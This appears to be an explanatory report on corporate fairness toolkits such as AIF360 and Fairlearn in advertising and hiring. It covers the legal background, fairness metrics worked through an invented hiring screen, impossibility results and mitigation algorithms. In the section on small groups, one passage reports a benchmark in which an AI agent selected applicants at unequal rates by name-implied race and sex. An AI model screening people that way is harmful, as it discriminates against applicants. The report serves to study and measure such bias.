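# Corporate fairness toolkits in advertising and hiring, and the evidence on whether they reduce discrimination

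## What are fairness toolkits, and where could they act in advertising and hiring?

A fairness toolkit is a software library that computes fairness metrics for a dataset or a machine-learning model and often includes algorithms to reduce the gaps it finds between groups. IBM, Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn released the best-known ones between 2018 and 2020, and most of them are free. A data scientist loads a table of past decisions, names the column that holds race, sex or age, and gets numbers comparing the groups. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced IBM's toolkit, lists hiring with mortgage lending and prison sentencing among the settings where model errors matter most. IBM later offered a version to advertisers, in 2022.

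### Scores, thresholds and protected attributes

Most of these models are classifiers, which put each case into a category, such as whether or not to invite an applicant or show a user an ad. A classifier usually first produces a score that estimates how likely some outcome is, and a threshold turns that score into a decision. If a résumé screener gives scores from 0 to 1 and the employer sets the threshold at 0.6, an applicant with 0.63 goes through and one with 0.58 does not. To build the classifier, the developer supplies a file of past cases, each with its features (years of experience, degree, postcode) and a label that records what happened, such as "hired" or "not hired". A learning algorithm then searches for the scoring rule that best reproduces the labels.

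In fairness research, a favourable outcome is one that benefits the person, such as a loan or a job. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, by which an analyst compares groups. Bellamy and colleagues also list caste and religion, and stress that the right attributes depend on the application.

A model can treat groups unequally even if nobody programmed it to. Suppose managers at a firm hired 30% of qualified men and 15% of equally qualified women. An algorithm trained on those decisions as labels will tend to score women lower, because lower scores for women reproduce the labels. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, the post that launched the toolkit, names prejudice in the labels as one source of bias and uneven sampling as another. When older workers are a small share of the training data, the algorithm has little to learn from about them, and mistakes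 on them barely affect its overall accuracy. In the opinion piece *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), likewise argues that the data behind AI screeners does not sufficiently reflect all workers.

Deleting the protected attribute from the data seldom solves the problem, because other columns act as proxies for it. Postcode correlates with race in many American cities, and career gaps correlate with motherhood. An algorithm that never receives the sex column can still infer much of it from the others.

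*Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the toolkit that began at Microsoft, distinguishes allocation harms, where a system withholds an opportunity or resource, from quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for one group. Its example of an allocation harm is a medical system that was less likely to pick Black patients for extra care than white patients of similar health. It cites image software with higher error rates on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men as a quality-of-service harm. The harms from job ads and hiring screens are mostly allocation harms.

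### The main toolkits and what their makers say they are for

| Toolkit | Owner | Release | Licence | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) | IBM; LF AI since 2020 | 2018 | Apache 2.0 | Metrics and mitigation algorithms |
| Fairlearn | Microsoft; independent since 2021 | 2018 | MIT | Metrics and mitigation algorithms |
| What-If Tool | Google | 2018 | Apache 2.0 | Visual probing: edit a case, move a threshold, compare groups |
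| Fairness Indicators | Google | 2019 | Apache 2.0 | Metrics by group at several thresholds |
| LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit | LinkedIn | 2020 | BSD 2-Clause | Metrics on very large datasets |
| SageMaker Clarify | Amazon | 2020 | Commercial cloud service | Metrics on data and models, explanations of predictions |
| audit-AI | pymetrics, a hiring-assessment company | 2018 | MIT | Tests for group differences in pass rates |
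| Aequitas | University of Chicago | 2018 | Non-commercial at first | Audit reports for analysts and policymakers |

Most of these tools mainly measure fairness. AIF360 and Fairlearn also include a range of algorithms that change a model or its outputs, and they have the fullest statements of purpose.

IBM's researchers built AIF360 as a summer project. In their launch post, they hoped it would "make the world more equitable for all". Their goals in the paper were more modest. They wanted to give researchers a common framework for comparing methods and to help "the transition of fairness research algorithms to use in an industrial setting". The first release had 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms. In July 2020, IBM moved the project to LF AI, a Linux Foundation body, which now lists ten algorithms and names human capital management among the fields the toolkit serves.

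Bellamy and colleagues write that the toolkit's metrics and algorithms, which concern who gets which benefits and goods, "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". No one metric suits every context, so users have to choose. Early mock-ups of IBM's web demonstration overwhelmed even people who knew AI, and the designers reduced the number of options. The seven ready-made datasets in the first release covered income, credit, criminal recidivism, bank marketing and medical spending. None recorded who saw an online ad or who passed a hiring screen.

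Weerts and colleagues go further, writing that it is "not possible to fully 'de-bias' a system or to guarantee fairness" because unfairness has social as well as technical sources. They describe Fairlearn as a tool to help assess harms and weigh trade-offs, and they accept that sometimes the right answer is not to deploy the system. They also keep legal terms out of Fairlearn's documentation because they see AI fairness and anti-discrimination law as related but distinct.

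Fairlearn's main measuring function takes the true outcomes, the model's predictions and the group to which each person belongs. Without the group data, it can't compare groups. Correcting a model requires more than measuring it, and Bellamy and colleagues sort the methods by what the user can change. Someone who can edit the training data can correct it before training, and someone who controls the training procedure can build in a fairness constraint. A customer who can change neither can only adjust the model's outputs. A toolkit therefore helps someone who has both the model, or at least its decisions, and data on the people it judged. In advertising and hiring, one company often has the model and another has the data.

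### An online ad, step by step

In ad targeting, the advertiser describes who may see the ad, for example by region, age range, recent visits to its website or a list of customers' email addresses. The platform, such as Meta, Google or LinkedIn, matches this description to its own user records and runs any model that widens the audience, for instance to users who resemble past customers. The advertiser sees the targeting options and an estimate of audience size but can't access the underlying records.

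**Creative selection.** Advertisers commonly prepare several versions of an ad, with different pictures or wording, and let software choose among them. The software uses a model to predict which version will bring a conversion, the action the advertiser wants, such as a click. The model may belong to the platform. If it belongs instead to the advertiser, its agency or a software vendor, that company keeps the log of who saw each version and who responded. An outside toolkit has the best chance of being useful at this step, and IBM aimed its advertising release here.

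**Auction.** When a user opens a page or an app, advertisers whose targeting includes that user compete for the ad space. The big social platforms combine each bid with their own prediction of how the user will respond, so the highest bid does not always win. The advertiser sets a budget and a goal, while the platform owns the prediction model and its data. On independent websites, a buying service bids on the advertiser's behalf using its own predictions.

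**Delivery.** Ad delivery is the platform's automated choice, made through thousands of these auctions, of which users in the advertiser's target audience see the ad. The platform updates its predictions as users respond. Afterwards the advertiser receives a summary, which on Meta's platforms has included age and gender but not race.

An employer can use AIF360 to examine its own model for choosing ad creatives, but not the platform's auction, and it gets only coarse data on who is shown its ads. The platform could run a toolkit on every step if it had, or could estimate, its users' protected attributes.

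### A hiring funnel, step by step

Hiring begins with the **job ad**. If the employer pays to distribute it online, the platform controls the auction and delivery, as it does for other ads. The next stage is **sourcing**, in which recruiters search a professional network or résumé database for people to approach. The network's ranking model determines who appears on the first page of results, and the network holds the profiles and records of recruiters' clicks. LinkedIn is unusual in owning such a model, the data and a fairness toolkit.

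In **screening**, the step most people have in mind when they talk about hiring algorithms, software scores résumés, tests or recorded interviews, and applicants below the threshold go no further. Typically a vendor controls the model, while the employer keeps the application files, any race and sex data that applicants volunteer, and the knowledge of who did well in the job. Neither side can do a full fairness analysis alone, so whether one gets done depends heavily on the contract between them. A vendor that collects its own demographic data, as pymetrics did when it wrote audit-AI, is better placed to do the analysis.

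The last step is a **human decision**, such as a manager picking one of five finalists. There is no model to repair, but the employer can still compute selection rates, the share of each group that is selected.

Because the steps follow one another, a fair result at one step can preserve a gap from an earlier one. Suppose an ad for a warehouse job reaches 8,000 men and 2,000 women, 5% of each group apply, and the screener passes half of the applicants of each sex, leaving 200 men and 50 women. A toolkit applied to the screener would show equal selection rates and flag no problem, yet four out of five people on the shortlist would be men. The gap arose in ad delivery, and the employer never held the data from that step.

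### What the law asks of an employer, landlord or lender

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits intentional job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can also be unlawful because of its unequal effects. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes the steps in a case. The plaintiff must first show that a specific selection procedure causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused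 to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule of thumb. Under this rule, it is a warning sign if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. If a screener passes 60% of men and 42% of women, the impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, and the employer should expect questions. The ratio alone doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law, since a gap can arise by chance in a small applicant pool and the employer may have a good defence. IBM's toolkit labels this ratio "disparate impact", which could lead users to mistake it for a legal finding.

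The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. One of Fairlearn's algorithms sets a separate threshold for each group, so an employer that used it to set hiring-test cutoffs by race or sex would risk violating the Act, even if it was trying to comply.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing ads as well as sales and rentals, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers lending. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer-law group NCLC.

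The federal government has since turned against the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, stopped using the doctrine in supervision and enforcement. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency then issued a final rule, effective 21 July 2026, under which the credit statute does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August.

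The turning point for hiring was a Justice Department opinion, published on 9 June 2026, that called the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. The department argues that holding employers liable for unequal outcomes, regardless of intent, pressures them to discriminate by race to avoid liability. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose, while the plaintiff must both prove direct causation and identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap in outcomes. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC approved a final rule in December rescinding the Uniform Guidelines. The rescission also ends the four-fifths rule as EEOC guidance.

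Title VII has not changed. Crowell & Moring note that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims under the statute. The National Law Review notes that, despite rescission, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue, courts may still treat the old validation principles as persuasive, and a growing number of states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers have, however, lost a federal safe harbour and an agreed method for proving their defence.

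The change also affects the data that toolkits need. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large employers to report their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued to NPR that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know its employees' race and gender. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" and would make it harder to prove. Employers may still collect the information. But if they followed Lucas's view and applied it to job applicants too, a data scientist running Fairlearn on a hiring model would lose the race and gender data needed to compare groups.

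## Which fairness metrics do the toolkits compute, and can a model satisfy them all?

A data scientist who does have data on applicants' race or sex can get dozens of fairness metrics from a toolkit, and nearly all of them come from one small table of counts. Take an invented hiring screen with 100 male and 100 female applicants. According to the employer's records, 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The screen sorts them like this:

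| Group | Qualified, passed | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, passed | Unqualified, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Women | 24 | 6 | 6 | 64 |

Statisticians call the four columns true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Five rates follow from them:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group that is qualified: 0.50 for men and 0.30 for women.
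- The selection rate (SR) is the share that passes, which here also comes to 0.50 and 0.30.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people who pass: 40/50 for men and 24/30 for women, so 0.80 for both.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people who pass: 10/50 = 0.20 for men and 6/70 = 0.086 for women.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of those passed who are qualified: 0.80 for both.

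### The main metrics

| Metric | Formula | This screen | Ready-made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | SR(women) − SR(men) | −0.20 | AIF360, Fairlearn, LiFT |
| Impact ratio | SR(women) / SR(men) | 0.60 | AIF360, Fairlearn |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR(women) − TPR(men) | 0 | AIF360, Fairlearn |
| Average odds difference | ½ × [(FPR(women) − FPR(men)) + (TPR(women) − TPR(men))] | −0.057 | AIF360 |
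| Predictive parity | PPV(women) − PPV(men) | 0 | AIF360, as a gap in 1 − PPV |
| Calibration | At every score, the same share of women and men is qualified | Fails | Not in AIF360's list |
| Theil index | (1/n) × Σ (b/μ) ln(b/μ) | 0.111 | AIF360 |

The survey *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) reports that the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT) covers statistical parity and equalised odds, which is related to the average odds difference. Google's Fairness Indicators charts each group's rates and leaves the user to judge the gaps between groups.

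The first two metrics compare selection rates and ignore qualifications. Both show a disparity in this screen, and its impact ratio fails the four-fifths rule. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) turned that rule into a machine-learning metric named after the legal doctrine of disparate impact. Fairlearn's guide, *Common fairness metrics*, warns that the 80% threshold has no validity outside US federal employment law, which would rule it out as a standard for most advertising.

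The sign of a difference can be misleading because tools interpret it differently. AIF360 subtracts the selection rate of the group the user marked as privileged, so −0.20 means that women are selected less often. IBM's *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric*, a help page for its commercial data platform, gives the opposite interpretation, that values below zero favour the monitored group. Fairlearn subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest, which gives 0.20 here, so its result is never negative.

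Equal opportunity compares pass rates only among qualified people, and the screen has no gap on that measure. The average odds difference averages the gaps among qualified and unqualified people, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. If the employer screened men as before but chose 50 of the 100 women by lottery, on average 15 of the 30 qualified women and 35 of the 70 unqualified women would pass, so both rates for women would be 0.50. The TPR gap would be −0.30, the FPR gap +0.30, and the average odds difference zero. Fairlearn's equalised odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, ignoring sign, which is 0.30 for the lottery and 0.114 for the original screen.

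Calibration applies to scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, illustrate it with advertising, where an estimated click probability should mean the same thing for men and for women. If the example's screen gave only two scores, "pass" and "fail", 80% of the men who passed and 80% of the women who passed would be qualified. Among those who failed, 20% of the men (10 of 50) and 8.6% of the women (6 of 70) would be qualified. The screen therefore has predictive parity, which concerns only those who pass, but is not calibrated.

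The Theil index comes from the study of income inequality. AIF360 gives each person a benefit equal to the prediction minus the label plus 1. An unqualified person who passes gets 2, a qualified person who is rejected gets 0, and everyone else gets 1. The average benefit in the example is 1. Only the 16 people with a benefit of 2 add to the sum, so the index is 16 × 2 ln 2 / 200 = 0.111. The between-group version replaces each person's benefit with their group's average, which is 1 for both sexes, so it is zero. A screen that made no errors would bring the ordinary index to zero too, but it would pass 50 men and 30 women, so the impact ratio would still be 0.60.

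### Why 71 metrics amount to a few ideas

The 71 metrics in AIF360's first release include accuracy measures, raw totals and distances between datasets. Many of the others are redundant. Once a group's size is known, three numbers (base rate, TPR and FPR) determine all four cells of its confusion matrix, so for two groups six numbers determine every rate in the table. The toolkit reports each rate for each group and for everyone, and Bellamy and colleagues describe "difference" and "ratio" functions that turn any rate into two more metrics. The false negative rate has its own difference and ratio, even though it is 1 − TPR. "Equal opportunity difference" is another name for the TPR difference.

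The toolkits' metrics address four basic questions: who gets selected, how often the model is wrong about people with the same true outcome, how well a given prediction or score matches actual outcomes in each group, and how unevenly errors fall across individuals.

In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) tested how much the metrics overlap. They computed 26 of AIF360's classification metrics on seven public datasets, 25 times each, for a plain model and two corrected ones. Grouping the metrics that rose and fell together gave seven clusters, and they recommend testing one metric from each cluster that matters. They also applied AIF360's cut-offs, which treat differences within ±0.1 and ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 as fair. Depending on the dataset, 23% to 77% of the metrics fell outside these ranges.

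Metrics that correlate on seven research datasets can still diverge on an employer's own applicants. The clustering puts the statistical parity difference and the TPR difference together, and Bellamy and colleagues also noticed that their four main metrics seemed to correlate. But in the example, because the base rates differ, the statistical parity difference is −0.20, which fails AIF360's cut-off, while the TPR difference is a perfect 0.

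### Why a model cannot satisfy them all

The screen's TPR and precision are equal across the sexes and its FPR is not. This follows from arithmetic. Precision fixes how many unqualified people pass for each qualified one: false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV. In a group of n people there are TPR × p × n true positives and (1 − p) × n unqualified people. Dividing the false positives by the unqualified people gives

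FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For men this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and for women it is 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.086. Since PPV and TPR are the same for both groups, the whole gap comes from the base rates.

Closing the FPR gap would make another metric unequal. Raising the women's FPR to 0.20 while keeping precision at 0.80 would require a TPR of 1.87, which is impossible because a rate cannot exceed 1. Passing 14 unqualified women instead of 6 would equalise both error rates but cut precision for women to 24/38, or 0.63, and the impact ratio would still be 0.76. Equal selection rates would require passing 50 women, of whom at most 30 could be qualified, so precision could not exceed 0.60.

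Chouldechova (2017) derived the formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to settle an argument about COMPAS, a score US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the maker, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true, because 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

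Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If qualified people average y and unqualified people average x, then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). So if x and y are the same for both groups, p must be too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1).

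The conflict therefore arises when base rates differ and the model makes mistakes, as is the case for almost any hiring screen. It arises however the model was built, and for human judges too. Using separate cut-offs for each group only moves the gap from one metric to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to match the first group's, at about 27%, but also admits people with a smaller chance of being qualified.

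### How far approximate fairness helps

Few employers need rates to match exactly. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if the groups may differ by a few percentage points. It first considers FPR, the false negative rate and overall accuracy, and derives the share of all possible pairs of error rates in one group that allow a near match in the other. If γ is the tolerance and ε the gap in base rates, the share is 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε². With the example's base rates and a five-point tolerance, it is 0.75.

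That version of the problem is easier than Chouldechova's, though, because accuracy is easier to match across groups than precision. A screen that errs on 20% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people is 80% accurate whatever a group's base rate. With precision in place of accuracy, Bell and colleagues found no simple formula and counted solutions by computer. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a ten-point tolerance. With a five-point tolerance, they found many solutions when base rates differed by less than 20 points, which is the gap in the example.

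A ten-point tolerance helps here. If the men's results stay the same and the screen passes 26 qualified and 9 unqualified women, the women's TPR is 0.87, FPR 0.13 and precision 0.74, all within ten points of the men's figures. The screen would have to pass two more qualified women than before and only three more unqualified ones, and the impact ratio would be 0.70. No selection within those tolerances can pass more than 38 women, so the ratio cannot exceed 0.76. An employer can therefore roughly equalize error rates and precision and still fall short of the four-fifths threshold.

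Bell and colleagues also looked for such selections in five real datasets covering exams, loans, diabetes and census outcomes. For 14 of the 16 combinations of outcome and group in their main results, a selection of some size met the limits on FPR, false negative rate and precision without losing precision. One of the two failures was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural and 9% for urban students. Short lists were easier to balance than long ones, which is encouraging for recruiters with few interview slots. But the solver picked people using their true outcomes, so the result shows only that a fair list exists. An employer would still have to train a model to find it without knowing who will turn out to be qualified.

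The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues also has an approximate version, in which the data must come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. This fits Bell's finding, since five or ten points is a generous tolerance. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), working at LinkedIn and MIT, built an optimiser that adjusts a model's outputs to satisfy statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity as nearly as possible at the same time. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids the conflict in another way, by requiring calibration for the scores and equal error rates for the yes-or-no decisions made with them.

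### Metrics for ranked lists

Recruiters who search a professional network get an ordered list, with no pass mark. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the metrics that LinkedIn used for such lists. The simplest is skew at the top k:

Skew@k = ln(group's share of the top k / group's desired share)

Suppose the first page shows 25 of the example's applicants and 5 are women, a share of 0.20. If the desired share is women's share of qualified applicants, 30/80 or 0.375, the skew is ln(0.20/0.375) = −0.63. If it is their share of all applicants, 0.50, the skew is ln(0.20/0.50) = −0.92. Because skew is a logarithm, double the desired share gives +0.69 and half gives −0.69. The share of qualified applicants corresponds to equal opportunity and the share of all applicants to statistical parity, so choosing a desired share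 raises the same dispute over qualifications. Meta's measure of ad delivery similarly compares a group's share of the people shown an ad with its share of the eligible audience.

Skew measures one group at one cut-off. Geyik and colleagues cover several groups by reporting the lowest and highest skew among them, and cover every position with normalised discounted KL divergence (NDKL). KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. NDKL computes it for the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, then takes a weighted average. The value for the top i has a weight of 1/log₂(i + 1), so imbalance at the top of the list counts most.

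In a four-person list with a desired share of one half for each sex, the orders man-woman-man-woman and man-man-woman-woman both have zero skew at 4. Their NDKL values are 0.28 and 0.45, so NDKL reflects the lower placement of women in the second list. But woman-woman-man-man also scores 0.45, so the metric does not show which group is at a disadvantage, a drawback that Geyik and colleagues acknowledge. A short list also cannot score zero on NDKL, because the first person is always of one sex or the other.

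### Small groups and rare events

A hiring screen can look fair by sex and by race and still be unfair to intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes at once. Suppose it passes 40 of 50 white men, 20 of 50 Black men, 20 of 50 white women and 40 of 50 Black women. Men and women each pass at 60%, as do Black and white applicants, yet Black men and white women pass at half the rate of the others. Some tools search for the worst-off groups automatically, as IBM's advertising toolkit does with a method called subset scanning.

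Combining groups can also make decisions look biased when they aren't. Fairlearn cites graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when men were admitted at a higher rate overall. But only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, while six showed a bias against men. Women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments.

Splitting the data finely leaves few people in each group. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, give the example of the Adult dataset, 48,842 census records that researchers often use to test fairness tools. Some combinations of race and gender in it have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one. Bell and colleagues add that base rates differ at least as much between intersectional groups as between broader groups, which makes it harder to satisfy several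 metrics at once.

To summarize disparity across groups, Fairlearn uses the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, while AIF360 and LiFT use inequality indices from the Theil family. Lum and colleagues show that such summaries overstate disparity on average, because they count random variation between small groups as disparity. For example, the expected estimate of a rate's variance across groups equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance. Lum and colleagues simulated a model that was 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people. Uncorrected 95% uncertainty intervals, made by resampling the data, contained the true variance of zero in none of 1,000 runs, while their corrected intervals contained it in 99.7%. On the Adult data, the uncorrected method found clear differences in true positive rate by race and by age, but the corrected method could not rule out zero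 difference.

Ratios are least reliable when the event is rare, as it is in advertising. Say 1,000 men and 1,000 women see an ad, and the true conversion rate is 0.5% for both, so each group should yield about five conversions. By chance alone, the lower observed rate will be less than 80% of the higher one in about 70% of such campaigns. The hiring example's ratio of 0.60 is also uncertain. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.86, which excludes equality but includes 0.80. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) gives a method for computing such intervals, and Lum and colleagues note that neither Fairlearn nor LiFT reported uncertainty for its disparity measures.

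*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) found that noise can reverse the direction of a gap. In its tests of models that predict people's occupations, the gender gap in TPR for surgeons usually went one way in small samples but sometimes the other, since the model had labelled only 41 people in the test data as surgeons. The gap in selection rates was steadier, and the paper recommends it for small samples. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, found an impact ratio below 0.80 in one of 34 comparisons. In that hiring task, the agent selected 50% of applicants with names typical of white men and 65% of those with names typical of Black women. The paper treats this only as a screening result, because it rests on 24 invented profiles and the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error.

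Significance tests have the opposite weakness, since large samples can make even small gaps significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 48% differ significantly, even though the impact ratio is 0.96. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study of personnel selection, reports the ratio for this reason. An employer needs to know both the size of the gap and the uncertainty around it.

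### What the metrics leave out

Most of these metrics rely on the label being correct. In the example, "qualified" came from the employer's records. Suppose 50 women were qualified, but past managers had wrongly rated 20 of them unqualified. The screen passed 24 women labelled qualified and 6 labelled unqualified, so it passed between 24 and 30 of the 50. The true TPR for women would be 0.48 to 0.60, against 0.80 for men, while the toolkit reported an equal opportunity difference of zero. Statistical parity doesn't use the label and would have flagged the screen. Fairlearn therefore suggests it where the data are known to be biased, and warns that equalised odds may mean little there.

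The user also has to declare which outcome is favourable, and may choose badly. In the bank marketing data that ships with AIF360, the favourable outcome is that the customer takes out a term deposit after a telephone campaign, which is what the bank wanted. A click on an ad likewise benefits the advertiser first. If an ad for an overpriced loan had equal conversion rates across groups, it would harm them at the same rate. The favourable outcome can also depend on how a score is used. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to direct high-risk people towards support, so the "bad" label brings a benefit.

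The metrics also cover only the model's output. A recruiter may phone only the first ten of the 80 people who passed, and no metric of the screen covers that choice. The results of a screen can also affect later models. In the lottery described above, both sexes pass at a rate of 0.50, which satisfies statistical parity exactly, but only 30% of the women who pass are qualified, compared with 80% of the men. Fairlearn quotes a textbook version of the same case, in which a company hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another at equal rates. The second group then performs worse on the job because of the careless hiring, and the company may train its next model on those records.

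## How do the mitigation algorithms work, and do they hold up on test data?

When a metric shows a gap, AIF360 and Fairlearn provide algorithms to shrink it. Researchers call a method pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing, depending on whether it acts before, during or after training. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications on the subject. Most toolkit users will meet only a handful of methods, and the hiring screen with 200 applicants is small enough to work through them by hand.

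### Before training: reweighing

Reweighing leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts. In the example, 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women are qualified according to the employer's records, so a learning algorithm can pick up a link between being a man and being qualified. To remove the link, reweighing gives each record this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

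The numerator is the share of records that would have that sex and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share.

| Records | Number | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Unqualified men | 50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 60 |
| Qualified women | 30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 40 |
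| Unqualified women | 70 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 60 |

In the weighted data, 40% of each sex is qualified. The algorithm then trains as usual, except that a mistake on a qualified woman counts as 1.33 mistakes and a mistake on a qualified man counts as 0.80. The employer needs to know people's sex only for the training records.

Giving men and women equal weighted rates of qualification does not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose a model uses only one feature, whether an applicant holds a certificate. Among qualified applicants, 80% of each sex hold it, as do 40% of unqualified men and 10% of unqualified women. In the weighted data, 68% of certificate holders are qualified, against 15% of everyone else, so the model selects all the holders, 60 men and 31 women. It would select the same number without the weights. The gap remains because the certificate is still a proxy for sex, even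 though reweighing removed the link between sex and the label.

Other pre-processing methods alter the records themselves. Bellamy and colleagues describe three of these methods in AIF360. Optimised pre-processing edits features and labels, while the disparate impact remover edits features but keeps the ranking of people within each group. The third, learning fair representations, replaces each record with an encoding that keeps most of the information but obscures the protected attribute.

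### During training: a learner against a penalty

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, set out the method behind Fairlearn's reductions algorithms. The user chooses a fairness condition and a tolerance. For statistical parity, the condition is that each group's selection rate stays within the tolerance of the overall rate. Among the models that meet the condition, the method looks for the one with the fewest errors. It does this as a game between a learner, which picks models, and a penalty, which makes broken conditions expensive:

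1. The learner trains an ordinary model with no penalty. Suppose it passes 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The overall rate is 40%, so with a tolerance of two points each group breaks the condition by eight points.
2. The program turns those violations into new costs. Normally a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0. A penalty of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the cost of passing any man and takes 0.2 off the cost of passing any woman.
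3. The learner trains a new model that minimises the new total cost.
4. The program measures the gaps again and raises the penalty where a condition still fails. The rounds stop when neither a new model nor a new penalty could improve its side's result by more than a preset amount.

The effect on an individual depends on whether the model uses sex as a feature. If it does, passing a man whose chance of being qualified is q has an expected loss of (1 − q) + 0.2, and rejecting him has an expected loss of q. The model therefore applies a separate threshold to each sex, passing a man only if q is above 0.6 and a woman only if it is above 0.4.

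If the model does not use sex, the penalty works through proxies. A person whose record looks 90% likely to belong to a man faces an average penalty of 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16 and needs a q of 0.58. A woman with a career typical of men would need that higher q too.

The output is a collection of models from the different rounds. For each applicant, the software picks one at random and uses its decision, so two people with identical records can get different answers. An employer might struggle to explain that to the rejected applicant. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a grid search, which tries a range of fixed penalties and keeps a single model. It is practical only when there are few groups, since with four groups the search already has three dimensions for statistical parity and six for equalised odds.

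The tolerance is also easy to misread. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which proposes standard information sheets for mitigation methods, notes that in AIF360's grid-search version the gap between two groups can be twice the bound the user sets. With an overall pass rate of 40% and a bound of five points, the screen could pass 45% of the men and 35% of the women. That would meet the user's setting, but the impact ratio of 0.78 would fail the four-fifths rule.

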